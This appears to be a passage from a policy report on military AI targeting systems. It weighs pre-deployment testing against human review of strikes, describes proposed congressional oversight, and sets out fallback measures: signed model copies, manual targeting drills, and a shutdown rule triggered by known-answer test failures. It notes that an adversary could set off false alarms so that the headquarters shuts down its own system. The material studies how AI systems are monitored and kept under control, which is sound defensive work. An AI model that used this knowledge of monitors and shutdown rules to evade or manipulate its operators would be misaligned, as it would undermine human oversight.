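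People who want more testing say it makes forces more effective. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Bastian says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that "our warfighters deserve to know the AI they're using is secure". GAO argues that responsible development lets soldiers adopt AI quickly and with confidence.

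The two sides are partly talking about different delays. Testing before fielding postpones a new model's arrival but does not slow decisions once the model is in use. If each update took two weeks to test, a unit would receive it two weeks later, but its officers could still make a decision in three minutes. The conflict is more serious when an update fixes a known weakness, because the unit remains exposed during testing.

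Human review slows decisions, though possibly by less than its critics fear. Suppose officers spent two minutes checking each target at each of three stages. At 340 strikes a day, this would take 34 hours of staff time daily, or between four and five officers on eight-hour shifts. The real number would be higher because officers would also have to review nominations that never became strikes.

A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for safeguards in the next annual defence law. With reporting requirements, the Pentagon could learn about a compromised supplier sooner, but a contractor could ignore voluntary guidance.

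### Fallback and recovery

Tests and monitors are of little use if a headquarters doesn't know what to do when one raises an alarm. The headquarters needs an approved copy of the model to restore, a manual procedure that staff have practised, and someone with the authority to switch the system off.

Restoring the model is usually the quickest step. The 70 GB model in the earlier example would reload from a local disk in 35 seconds, but sending it to an outpost over a 10-megabit-per-second link would take more than 15 hours. An outpost therefore needs its own copy, and staff should check the copy's signature before loading it. They should also keep the previous approved version, because reloading the latest update would bring back any fault that arrived with it. The older version may lack recent fixes, so it is a temporary solution.

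If no trustworthy copy exists, staff have to work by hand. If each decision then took two or three hours instead of three minutes, as Leonguerrero's figures suggest, the same staff would make between one-fortieth and one-sixtieth as many decisions. A headquarters that had been supporting 340 strikes a day would manage six to nine. This is a crude estimate based on one officer's account of one drill, but staff clearly could not work through the whole queue, so they would have to agree in advance which targets to handle first.

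Rehearsals, which Kunertova recommends for NATO's backup systems, would show how many decisions a particular staff can make by hand and which resources are missing. The older analysis systems that Maven replaced may no longer be available, and a targeting cell of 20 people cannot quickly grow to the 2,000 that similar work once required.

The authority to switch off a system matters most when its output still looks normal. An analyst whose only evidence is a failed test may hesitate to stop a system that a general is using. A written rule would make that decision easier. For example, the rule could require staff to reload the model after one new mistake on a known-answer test, and require the duty officer to switch the system off if it makes another mistake after reloading. The officer should not have to prove sabotage first.

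Such a rule would cause some unnecessary shutdowns. If false alarms led to one hour-long shutdown a week, the system would still be available more than 99% of the time. An enemy could try to set off an alarm just before attacking, so that the headquarters shut down its own system. The duty officer therefore also needs the authority to switch the system back on, and staff need to practise working without it at short notice.
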